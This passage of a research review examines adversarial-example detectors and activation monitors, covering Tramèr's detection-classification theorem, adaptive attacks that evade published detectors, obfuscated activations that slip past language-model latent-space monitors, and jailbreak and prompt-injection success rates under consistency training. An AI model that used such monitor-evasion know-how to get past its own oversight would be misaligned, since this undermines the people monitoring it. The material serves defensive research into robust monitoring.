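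This is what we would expect if a monitor is just another classifier, and the verifier also has the usual drawbacks of adversarial training. It labels unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures less accurately than the classifier it checks (85.7% against 93.4%). It also protects mainly against the kind of attack it was trained on, which limits how much each pixel can change. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it accepted about 95% of attacks that instead limited the total change to the picture, though it accepted only 38% on STL-10.

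In *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Rojas (2025) reports more mixed results. The thesis's detector trains small "student" networks to imitate the classifier's features on clean images, and treats a failure to imitate them as a sign of attack. Rojas compared it with three earlier detectors, including the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, against an attacker with perfect knowledge. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large share of attacks fooled both the classifier and the detector, whichever of the four detectors was used. On SVHN, attacks succeeded almost every time against the three earlier detectors but only about 20% of the time against Rojas's. On MNIST, they failed against all four.

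The failed attacks are weaker evidence than the successful ones because each attack ran for only 20 steps, and Rojas acknowledges that a longer search might do better. The results also show that tests with uninformed attackers are a poor measure of how well a detector resists informed ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector clearly beat Rojas's own when the attacker knew of neither, but an informed attacker could get past both.

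Rojas asks whether a more robust classifier's features would deviate less under attack, which would weaken detectors that model only those features. Rojas's detector might suffer less because it also uses information from the image itself. The thesis does not test either possibility.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

A record of failures doesn't prove that the next detector will fail. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) helps explain the failures by proving that a robust detector can, in principle, be turned into a robust classifier. Robust classifiers are notoriously hard to build, so robust detectors must be too.

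Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system, f, which returns either a label or ⊥, a symbol that means "rejected". An activation monitor fits this description if the system returns ⊥ whenever the alarm goes off. Let d be a distance between inputs, such as the largest change to any pixel. The system is robust at distance ε on an input x with correct label y if two conditions hold:

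f(x) = y

f(x̂) = y or f(x̂) = ⊥, for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. Under the second, the attacker wins only if the system accepts an altered input and answers it incorrectly.

Tramèr uses f to build a classifier g that never rejects anything. Given an input x̂, which may be an attack, g runs f on x̂ and returns f's label if f accepts. If f rejects x̂, g searches all the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns f's label for that point. If there is none, g guesses a label.

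Suppose f is robust at distance ε on x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The proof that g still answers correctly takes three steps.

1. The search succeeds. The clean input x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and f accepts it, because f(x) = y. So there is at least one point to find.
2. Whatever point x′ the search finds is close to x. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
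3. The label is right. Since x′ lies within ε of x, f must either reject it or label it y. The search returns only points that f accepts, so the label is y.

If f accepts x̂ immediately, the third step applies to x̂ itself. So whenever f is robust on an input at distance ε, g classifies that input correctly after any change of up to ε/2. If f is robust on 80% of inputs at distance ε, then g is robust on at least 80% at ε/2.

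A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a typical cat sits at 0 on a line and a typical dog at 10, and the detector accepts only inputs within 1 of either. An attacker who moves the cat by up to 8 can't reach the region accepted as dogs, so the system is robust at distance 8. By the theorem, there is then a classifier that is robust at distance 4. Given an input at 4, this classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and labels the input a cat. An input at 5 could be either a cat or a dog that someone has moved by 5, so no classifier can be right in both cases, though a detector can reject the input. Being able to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the distance at which a system can be robust. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

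Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labeled point within ε/2 of it. To see why this works, take a clean input x with label y and an altered input x̂ at distance ε or less. Some point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of both. The classifier is robust on x, so it labels this halfway point y. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier must give x̂ and the halfway point the same label, so that label is y too. (This needs a distance under which halfway points exist, as they do for the usual measures of change to an image.)

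The converse means that the watched model's robustness matters, because a sufficiently robust classifier could supply its own detector. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained models, is 93.6% accurate on unaltered pictures and 75.28% accurate when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. If 75.28% is its true worst-case accuracy, the construction turns it into a detector that withstands changes of up to 16/255 on about three-quarters of pictures. But the detector would also reject or mislabel about a quarter of unaltered pictures, because it rejects clean inputs that lie too close to another class. It also has to examine each input's neighbors, and the proof gives no reason to expect that a monitor that reads activations from a single run would do as well.

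### What published detectors imply

The theorem gives a way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr worked out how robust a classifier each of 14 published detectors implied, and compared that with the best classifiers known. Twelve of them implied a more robust classifier than anyone had built.

Most of the 14 had published false alarms and missed attacks separately, so Tramèr combined them with a cautious formula:

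robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate)

For *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, the figures on CIFAR-10 were 20%, 19% and 5%. The attacker could change each picture by a total distance of up to 4, so the theorem implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy at that distance. On MNIST, the same detector supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can replace one digit with another. The designers had tested their detector against adaptive attacks, but those attacks must have been much weaker than the strongest possible.

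The claimed performance of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied 81% accuracy against changes of 10/255 per pixel, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 59%. Robust classifiers have improved since, but not enough to make this claim plausible. No model in Bunzel's list exceeds 75.28% at 8/255, and accuracy can't rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes. Another detector on Tramèr's list implied 80% accuracy at 13/255, which none of Bunzel's models can reach either.

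Some of the 12 claims were more modest. One implied 43% where the best classifier had 36%, and another implied 7% where the best had 5%. The theorem doesn't prove any of the claims false, since a detector's designers might have made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the designers overestimated their detectors, because most had tested them against only a fixed set of attacks. Later attacks did break several of the detectors.

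The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far looks credible by the same test. On CIFAR-10, it had about 6% false alarms, 57% missed attacks and 7% ordinary errors for changes of up to 8/255. Together, these rates imply a classifier with roughly 30% accuracy at 4/255, well below the figure of about 79% that Tramèr gives for the best such classifier of 2021.

Defenses with mathematical guarantees can be used to check the theorem, because nobody can have overestimated their robustness. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy for a classifier was 39% at a distance of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A detector with guarantees reached 37% and 32% at twice those distances, 8/255 and 16/255. Both detector results are within two percentage points of what the theorem predicts.

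### Where the theorem stops

The theorem shows that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification. This is weaker than the claim that an attacker defeats any detector, because it would allow a perfect detector if a perfect classifier existed. Pessimism about detectors comes from extensive experience with classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small image changes as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

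The proof also puts no limit on computation. To classify one rejected picture, g has to search every possible picture within ε/2 of it, which is infeasible for a neural network's inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector where no practical robust classifier exists. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn unlimited computation into robustness. Robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power, and constructing g takes no more data than f did. This reply depends on what is currently known, so later research could undermine it.

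Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, account for computing limits and let the attacker submit any input, a setting where Tramèr's proof does not apply. They show that every learnable classification task is one of two kinds. For some tasks, a single attack fools every defender who has less than about the square root of the attacker's computing resources. For the rest, a defense exists that withstands every attacker at the same disadvantage. An attack "fools" a defender if most of the defender's answers are wrong and the defender flags the inputs about as often as natural ones.

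In one constructed task that, like writing text, has many acceptable answers, attackers can beat any fixed model up to a certain size, but a defender can still resist them by doing extra computation after seeing the input. The task is artificial and depends on cryptography, but it shows that some defenses may work even when every fixed model of that size can be beaten. A monitor that reads activations from one run adds very little of this extra computation.

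The theorem needs a distance between inputs, which is a problem for language models. One can define a distance between texts, such as the number of changed words, but it would not track whether a prompt is harmful. Changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and a jailbreak need not resemble any harmless prompt. Rando and colleagues trace the difference between image classifiers and language models to the goal of the defense. An altered picture of a cat should still get the label "cat", so it makes sense to ask how much the attacker altered it. A language model should never produce harmful output, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input to measure from.

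Another impossibility result, this one for text, doesn't depend on a measure of distance. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof covers only filters outside the model. They conclude that external filters alone can't make a model safe, which if anything is a reason to look at its internals. Experiments are needed to find out whether attackers can produce obfuscated activations in a language model, which lead to harmful behavior but look normal to a monitor.

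Finally, the theorem assumes the worst possible attack. A detector fails on an input if any change within the limit evades it, however hard that change is to find. Real attackers often can't see a monitor's parameters or scores, so a monitor that fails in theory might still stop most of them. But a monitor can also fail against an attacker who isn't trying to evade it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a test of an anomaly detector on two small language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-1.5B, using an attack that targeted only the models' refusals. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with the first model and 47 of 50 with the second, and the detector flagged none of them. The detector had ranked unsafe inputs well on a fixed set of examples, but the attack produced inputs unlike those examples, and they all scored below the alarm threshold.

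## The case that robustness helps monitoring

The third view builds on Tramèr's result that a sufficiently robust classifier can be turned into a detector, which is encouraging for monitoring. To get past a monitor, an attacker must produce activations that the monitor doesn't flag, but adversarial training limits how far a small change to the input can move the activations.

Suppose that a typical cat and a typical dog produce activations 10 units apart. The classifier picks whichever is nearer, and the monitor accepts the answer only if the activations lie within 2 units of the typical ones for that class. To pass off a typical dog as a cat, an attacker has to move the activations more than 5 units to change the answer and at least 8 to also get past the monitor. In an ordinary network, each unit of change to the picture might move the activations by up to 4 units, so an attacker who may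 change the picture by 6 units can easily do both. If adversarial training cuts that rate to 1, the same attacker can move the activations by only 6 units. This is enough to change the answer, but it leaves the activations between the two classes, where the monitor flags them.

The first view predicts the opposite, that surviving attacks look like cats. But this result depends on the numbers in the example. An attacker who is allowed to change the picture by 8 units gets past both. Adversarial training might also move the classes closer together or spread each one out, which would make attacks harder for the monitor to detect.

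### What robust activations preserve

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, provided early evidence that robust activations are more orderly. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, using the activations R(x) of the layer just before the final classification. For two unrelated pictures x₁ and x₂, they looked for the change δ to x₁ that minimizes

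‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

In the ordinary network, the altered picture looked almost exactly like x₁, but its activations were nearly the same as those of x₂. This is worse for monitoring than the failure of any particular detector, because any monitor that reads only that layer receives nearly the same numbers for two very different pictures.

In the robust network, the altered picture came to resemble x₂. Engstrom and colleagues could bring its activations close to those of x₂ only when they allowed changes much larger than those the network had been trained to resist. Distances between robust activations therefore track visible differences better. Adversarial training encourages this because it penalizes a network whose answers depend on changes too small to see. The effect also held for pictures of classes the network had never seen and even for random patterns.

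Engstrom and colleagues describe robust activations as approximately invertible. Starting from random noise, they could find a picture whose activations matched those of an original, and it resembled the original in its main features, though not in every pixel. A monitor on a robust network therefore receives something close to a summary of what is visible in the picture. But robust activations leave out most of the effect of small changes, so they contain little evidence of whether anyone has tampered with the picture.

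An attacker also only needs to cross the boundary between the classes and reach the region the monitor accepts, which doesn't require matching the activations of a particular cat. Engstrom and colleagues did not test a monitor, but when they allowed only small changes to a picture, its activations stayed far from the target's even though it showed some of the target's features. This gives each view some support. Attacks on a robust network do add real features of the wrong class, as the first view holds, but they may not add enough of them to look typical of that class.

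### Sparse autoencoders on robust models

A monitor could also read features instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one feature, so the autoencoder undoes some of the mixing that superposition causes.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ImageNet versions of ResNet-18. One was an ordinary network, and the other three were adversarially trained against total pixel changes of up to 1, 3 and 5 respectively. Each autoencoder had eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, but could use only 8, 16 or 32 of them at a time. With the same number in use, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

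A smaller reconstruction error could help a monitor in two ways. A monitor that reads only the autoencoder's features misses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so it would miss less if the error were smaller. The error could also serve as an anomaly score, and unusual inputs would stand out more if the error on normal inputs were low.

Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation. But a robust network might store less information, which would make its activations easier to rebuild even if its features overlapped as much as before. Adversarial training has also been found to increase the number of features in the deeper layers of a CIFAR-10 network, which is another reason for caution.

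Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in clean and attacked images. In the last of the network's four stages, clean images activated an average of 126 features, and strongly attacked images activated 351. A monitor should easily detect a difference that large, but they didn't test one. They also don't say which of the four networks they attacked. If it was the ordinary network, the result fits the first view just as well, because their robust toy network showed no such increase under attack.

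### Giving attacks a cluster of their own

Developers can also train a network so that attacks produce recognizable activations. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* assigns each class a fixed center μ in the space of activations, plus one extra center for attacks. The training program repeatedly attacks the current network and sorts the results. Clean pictures and failed attacks belong at the center of their true class, while attacks that fool both the classifier and the monitor belong at the extra center. If H(x) is the network's activation vector for picture x, training maximizes

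average of exp(−½‖H(x) − μ_class‖²) + average of exp(−½‖H(x) − μ_attack‖²)

The first average covers clean pictures and failed attacks, and the second covers successful attacks. Keeping them separate means that successful attacks still count when they become rare. Each term is largest when the activations are exactly at their assigned center. In use, the network picks the class with the nearest center, and the monitor raises an alarm if the activations are too far from that center.

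The researchers also trained a version without the extra center, which amounts to adversarial training with a distance-based monitor. The table gives the share of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 that fooled both the classifier and the monitor when the monitor flagged 1% of clean pictures. Pixel changes are given as fractions of the brightness range.

| Network and monitor | Pixel changes up to 0.03 | Pixel changes up to 0.06 | Total change (Euclidean) up to 1.0 |
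| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues, class probability | 44% | 80% | 67% |
| Trained without the extra center, distance to class center | 55% | 89% | 60% |
| Trained with the extra center, distance to class center | 40% | 61% | 48% |

All three robust networks did far better than the ordinary one. But an attack has to fool the classifier before the monitor matters, and a robust classifier is harder to fool, so this result may support the third view less strongly than it seems to.

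Another paper allows a rough estimate of how much the monitor contributed. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) report in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* that the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues was 87% accurate on clean pictures and 47% accurate under pixel changes of about 0.03. Attacks therefore reversed about 46% of its correct answers without a monitor, compared with 44% in the table with the class-probability monitor. The attacks in the two papers were not identical, but the comparison suggests that nearly all the protection came from the classifier and that, at that strict threshold, the monitor caught very few of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

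The attacks used in training changed pixels by up to 0.03, and the extra center made the most difference against attacks unlike these. But on handwritten digits, when the attacker could change 25 pixels by any amount, 45% of attacks succeeded with the extra center and only 12% without it. Even on CIFAR-10, its worst result was a 72% success rate for attacks that limited the sum of all pixel changes. Any benefit of the extra center comes from training the network to make attacks detectable, so it can't be credited to robustness alone.

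### Checking neighbors in the hidden layers

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) argue for the third view more directly in *Deep Latent Defence*. They expected adversarial training to give a detector more meaningful information because it leads a network to use more robust features. They adversarially trained a classifier, froze it, and attached small encoders to its early layers. Each encoder compresses a layer's activations into a shorter vector. The detector then finds the ten training pictures with the nearest vectors and counts how many belong to a class other than the one the classifier chose. If the classifier labels a picture "7" but most of its neighbors are 1s, the detector flags it.

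Training makes these neighborhoods meaningful. For a pair of pictures whose vectors are a distance D apart, the encoder minimizes

classification loss + ½(1 − Y)D² + ½Y·max(0, 1 − D)²

where Y is 0 if the pictures belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. The second term pulls pictures of the same class together. The third pushes pictures of different classes apart until they are at least 1 unit from each other. The classification loss ensures that the compressed vector still contains what the classifier needs. The encoders also train on attacked pictures.

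Zizzo and colleagues report how often the classifier was right under attack, and how often either the classifier was right or the detector flagged the input. These figures let us calculate how often the detector caught attacks that fooled the classifier. The detector also flagged about 2% of clean MNIST digits and 10% of clean SVHN house numbers.

| Dataset and attacker | Attacks that fool the classifier | Attacks that also evade the detector | Surviving attacks caught |
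| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, unaware of detector | 8.8% | 2.4% | 72% |
| MNIST, adaptive | 7.4% | 4.4% | 40% |
| SVHN, unaware of detector | 77.4% | 20.3% | 74% |
| SVHN, adaptive | 71.1% | 48.7% | 32% |

The detector caught almost three-quarters of the attacks by unaware attackers, which is a problem for the first view. These attacks were of the same kind that the network had trained to resist, so they are surviving attacks in the strict sense. Robustness had not made them look normal, at least to encoders trained to separate the classes. The detector missed most of the adaptive attacks, which supports the second view, although its AUROC under adaptive attack was still 0.982 on MNIST and 0.811 on SVHN.

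Avoiding the detector made the adaptive attack slightly less effective, as the third view predicts. The share of attacks that fooled the SVHN classifier fell from 77.4% to 71.1%. But the attacker could only approximate the neighbor check, which is hard to optimize against directly, so a better attack might succeed more often. Zizzo and colleagues also did not test their detector on a network without adversarial training, so their results don't show how much that training helped the detector.

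They placed the encoders in early layers because, they say, an attacked picture looks more and more like its target class as it passes through the network. This suggests a compromise between the first and third views, in which surviving attacks look normal in deep layers but not in early ones. Their data don't establish this, because they measured only how much each additional encoder improved on the earlier ones, and later encoders had fewer attacks left to catch.

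### Measuring how easily an input can be attacked again

The detector in *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the opening example of stranded attacks. Most attacks stop just after crossing the boundary between classes, so a small further change can reverse the answer again. Natural pictures usually lie farther from a boundary. The detector attacks each input it receives, counts the steps needed to change the answer, and raises an alarm if the count is unusually low.

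An attacker can respond by pushing the input farther across the boundary, but on a robust network this requires a larger change. Zhao and colleagues tested such attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a limit on the total change to the image. Attacks that barely crossed the boundary fooled the network 72% of the time, but the detector caught all of them. Attacks required to go farther fooled the network only 21% of the time, and those required to go farther still never fooled it. No version of the attack both fooled the network and evaded the detector more than 3% of the time.

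This is the best example of robustness and monitoring working together. Zhao and colleagues did not train the network to make attacks detectable, so the usual objection to jointly trained detectors doesn't apply. But they tested only one adaptive strategy and judged a more direct one computationally infeasible. Their detector also isn't an activation monitor, which would need only the model's normal run. In one test, the detector queried the model an average of 33 to 744 times per clean CIFAR-10 image, depending on the attack it used.

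*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) later tested the same detector against four standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 94% to 95% of attacks on average but also flagged about 14% of clean pictures, a high false-alarm rate. This confirms that the method works against standard attacks, but the paper did not check the result for adaptive attacks.

### Making the detector robust instead

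A robust detector may be enough even if the model it watches is not robust. Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class to accept clean pictures of that class and reject pictures of all other classes, even after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Under direct attack, two of the ten CIFAR-10 detectors had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95. Images that fooled the combined detectors also showed clearer features of the target class than images from attacks on an adversarially trained classifier.

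Yin and colleagues ran their own adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that such tests can miss stronger attacks. The detectors take the picture itself as input, so their success is weak evidence of what a robust model's activations contain.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, went further and left the classifier unchanged. They first trained detectors on ordinary attacks, which the detectors recognized with an AUROC of 1.00. Adaptive attacks, designed to fool both the detector and the classifier, reduced this to about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and close to 0 on SVHN. They then continued training the detectors on adaptive attacks. Afterwards, at a false-positive rate of 5%, at most 6% of these attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 and none on SVHN. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a similar recovery. An attack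 aimed at its detector reduced the share of attacks caught to 50.67%, and retraining on such attacks raised it to 95.74%.

If the results of Lapid and colleagues held up, they would weaken the third view. Their classifiers were at most 6% accurate under attack, so the monitor's robustness would matter much more than the model's. But the results look too good by Tramèr's test. They cover pixel changes of up to 16/255 and, after accounting for false alarms and ordinary errors, imply a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81% to 89% accuracy at 8/255, more than any model in Bunzel's list achieves. The trained verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, which also learned from adaptive attacks, did far worse even at the smaller limit of 8/255.

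One possible explanation is gradient masking, in which effective changes still exist but the defense makes them hard for an attack program to find. Vashagh and Razavi-Far warn that this can make a defense look robust when the attack has only failed to optimize. Lapid and colleagues observed that attacks on their retrained detectors stopped making progress after a few steps. They interpret this as robustness, but masking would produce the same pattern.

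Weak attacks can also make detectors with more modest claims look more robust than they are. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks reduced its detector's catch rate only from almost 100% to 85% at worst. In the same study, an adaptive attack got only 25.7% of previously detected attacks past a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* reports that adaptive attacks on such a detector succeeded 98% to 100% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 0.03. The two studies used different networks and attack limits, but a gap this large suggests that a stronger attack would also lower the first study's 85% catch rate.

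## Tests of detection on robust and ordinary models

The most direct test of whether robustness hides attacks is to run the same detector on an ordinary model and a robust one, using attacks that don't try to evade the detector. EleutherAI did this with image classifiers, as a side experiment in a blog post about language models, published in July 2024 or later. EleutherAI chose the Mahalanobis distance as the detector because it is simple and had worked well on the language models. The AUROC was about 0.8 on the ordinary classifier and at chance on the robust one, Carmon2019Unlabeled, a CIFAR-10 model from RobustBench. The result is easy to miss because, in its short summary on the forum LessWrong, EleutherAI calls adversarial images relatively easy to detect and leaves out the robust classifier.

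EleutherAI also tried a detector based on attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network's activations contributes to its output. One way to measure a contribution is ablation, which means replacing part of the activations with its average value and seeing how much the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change without rerunning the network:

effect ≈ (ā − a)·∂S/∂a

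Here a is the relevant part of the activations, ā is its average, and S is a number that summarizes the output. The gradient ∂S/∂a measures how strongly S responds to small changes in a. In the image test, EleutherAI estimated the effect of ablating the activations along the directions in which they vary most. A detector can then flag inputs for which the estimated effects are unusual. In principle, this could expose an attack whose activations look normal but affect the output in an unusual way.

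The attribution detector's accuracy depended heavily on the layer in the ordinary classifier, but in the robust one it was slightly above chance by about the same amount across layers. The attacks may therefore leave a faint trace in how the robust network uses its activations, but the effect is too small to be useful and was measured in only one model.

### Why the detector may have failed

One explanation is that attacks barely move a robust network's activations, so there is little to detect. This is plausible for attacks that fail. But a successful attack changes the answer, so it has to move the last layer's activations across a boundary between classes. Small movements can explain why a detector misses successful attacks in earlier layers, or on pictures that were already close to a boundary, but they can't fully explain misses near the output.

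Another explanation, which the first view predicts, is that the attacks that still succeed produce activations like those of normal members of the wrong class. The activations would then move a long way, but the detector would still classify them as normal.

Or the test may have been too weak to show anything general. EleutherAI's post doesn't name the attack or say whether the results include attacks that failed. Failed attacks could have diluted the result, and it is possible to work out by how much. If a share p of the attacks succeeded, then

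AUROC over all attacks = p × AUROC on successes + (1 − p) × AUROC on failures

Suppose the detector had an AUROC of 0.8 on the robust network's successful attacks, the same as on the ordinary network, and 0.5 on the failed ones. If half the attacks succeeded, the overall AUROC would be 0.65, which is clearly above chance. It would fall to 0.52 only if fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded. So dilution by failed attacks alone explains the chance result only if the attack was very weak.

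The choice of detector could matter more. EleutherAI describes a Mahalanobis distance with a single average for all normal data, rather than one for each class. Suppose cats lie around −5 on some axis and dogs around +5, each with a variance of 1. The overall average is 0 and the overall variance is 26. An attack that ends up at 0, halfway between the classes, has a squared distance of 0, so this detector rates it as more normal than almost any real cat or dog. A detector with separate class averages would give it a squared distance of 25 and flag it. If the third view is right, attacks on a robust network often get stuck between classes, where a single-average detector would miss them. On ordinary networks, detectors without class information work almost as well as those with it, but that may not hold for robust ones.

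### How far attacks move activations

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, provide the most detailed evidence for little movement. They compared activations on clean pictures with activations on attacked versions of the same pictures, layer by layer, for CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet. Their main measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold the clean activations, with one row per picture, and let Y hold the attacked ones. After subtracting each column's average,

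CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that the pictures have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both sets of activations, and a CKA near 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated.

In ordinary networks, activations on clean and attacked pictures were nearly the same in the early layers (up to a third of the network), but their similarity fell to near zero by the final layer. In robust networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. This held for several kinds of attack, but not for simulated snow. Wider robust networks showed a larger difference between clean and attacked pictures, which suggests that attacks may be easier for a monitor to detect in a network with more capacity. Ghofrani and colleagues found the same contrast between ordinary and robust networks, so it seems to be real.

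However, both comparisons mix successful and failed attacks. Cianfarani and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was 87.6% accurate on clean test pictures and 44.2% accurate under attack, so attacks failed on about half of the pictures it had classified correctly. The ordinary network was 94.9% accurate on clean pictures and 0% accurate under attack. Some of the difference in similarity therefore comes from the difference in success rates.

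CKA similarity between clean and attacked activations also can't establish whether a monitor will detect an attack. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, normal activations have variances of 4 and 0.25. If an attack adds 2 to the second entry of every activation, CKA is exactly 1, because subtracting the column averages removes the shift. But the Mahalanobis detector separates attacked from normal inputs with an AUROC of about 0.99 if normal activations follow a bell curve along each axis. If the attack instead gives each picture the normal activations of another picture chosen at random, CKA falls to nearly zero for a large set of pictures, but the detector does no better than chance.

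Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that CKA can miss the removal of directions that are very important for accuracy, but argue that this doesn't affect their use of the measure. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) checked a different result, that robust networks resemble one another, and found that other similarity measures agreed with CKA. But it also found that measures of overall similarity gave two networks' activations higher scores on pictures where the networks gave different answers than on pictures where they agreed. Activations can evidently be similar overall and still differ in whatever determines the answer.

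Cianfarani and colleagues found that ordinary and robust networks had very different activations on clean pictures, even with the same architecture and training data. A monitor fitted to an ordinary network is therefore unlikely to work on its robust counterpart without refitting. They also found that layers far apart resembled each other much more in robust networks than in ordinary ones. This similarity could make the choice of layer less important, and may be why EleutherAI's attribution detector gave similar results across the robust network's layers.

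### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would start with two networks that share an architecture and training data and differ only in adversarial training. The researchers would attack both without trying to evade a monitor, adjust the attack strength so that a similar share of attacks succeeded on each network, and keep only the successful ones. They would have to use test pictures, because the robust network of Cianfarani and colleagues was 98.2% accurate under attack on training pictures, which would leave almost no successful attacks to study.

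They would then take three measurements on the robust network, in the layers before the last few. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results.

| Measurement on successful attacks | Activations barely move | Attacks land among normal members of the wrong class | The detector was too weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the original picture's activations | Small | Large | Large |
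| Distance from clean pictures of the class the network chose | Unusually large | Normal | Unusually large |
| Success of a probe trained on other attacks | Near chance | Near chance | Well above chance |

If the activations barely move, a defender can still detect the attack by comparing them with the network's answer. A picture is suspicious if the network calls it a cat but its middle-layer activations are normal for a dog. The neighbor check of Zizzo and colleagues makes this kind of comparison in early layers, and it caught most surviving attacks when the attackers were unaware of it. The explanations can also apply to different layers, with activations moving little early in the network and looking normal for the wrong class near its end.

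### Training a language model to ignore the disguise

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on language models hardened through their internal representations. Several monitors were worse at detecting the attacks that still succeeded on these models than attacks on the original model, even though the attacks weren't designed to evade monitors. One anomaly detector did better on the hardened models.

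Activation consistency training, a newer way to harden a language model, acts even more directly on the activations a monitor uses. It teaches the model to process an attacked prompt as it would the clean version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They first tested the idea without training, on questions where the prompt nudged the model toward a wrong answer. As the small model Gemma 2 2B processed such a prompt, they overwrote its activations with those from the prompt without the nudge. This raised the share of cases in which the model resisted the nudge from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer raised it only to 65%.

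Activation consistency training makes the model produce something like the overwritten activations by itself. In the version of Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, training minimizes

average over prompt pairs of Σ over ℓ and t of ‖h(attacked prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the activation vector of the model in training, h₀ is that of the original model, ℓ runs over the layers, and t runs over the positions where both prompts have the same tokens at the end. In practice these are about six tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. The training doesn't constrain the activations on the attack text itself. A second term keeps activations on harmless prompts close to what they were before.

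Shah and colleagues compared this with output-level consistency training, which teaches the model to give the same response to both prompts but does not constrain its activations. They tested five reasoning models against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model reads. They trained a separate language model to attack each defended model, so the attacker adapted to the defense, but it had no monitor to evade. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, with 40 attempts per jailbreak case and eight per injection case.

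| Model | Jailbreaks: undefended | Activation-level | Output-level | Injections: undefended | Activation-level | Output-level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 37% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 96% | 59% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 100% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 88% | 33% | 57% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 91% | 50% | 43% |

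The activation-level method worked very well against jailbreaks but much less well against injections. When Shah and colleagues used it to train models against jailbreaks, the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. The output-level method lowered scores by at most about 2.4 points. Irpan and colleagues had found the output-level method better against jailbreaks, but on models that did not reason at length before answering. Shah and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, such as those using the model's own gradients, might still succeed.

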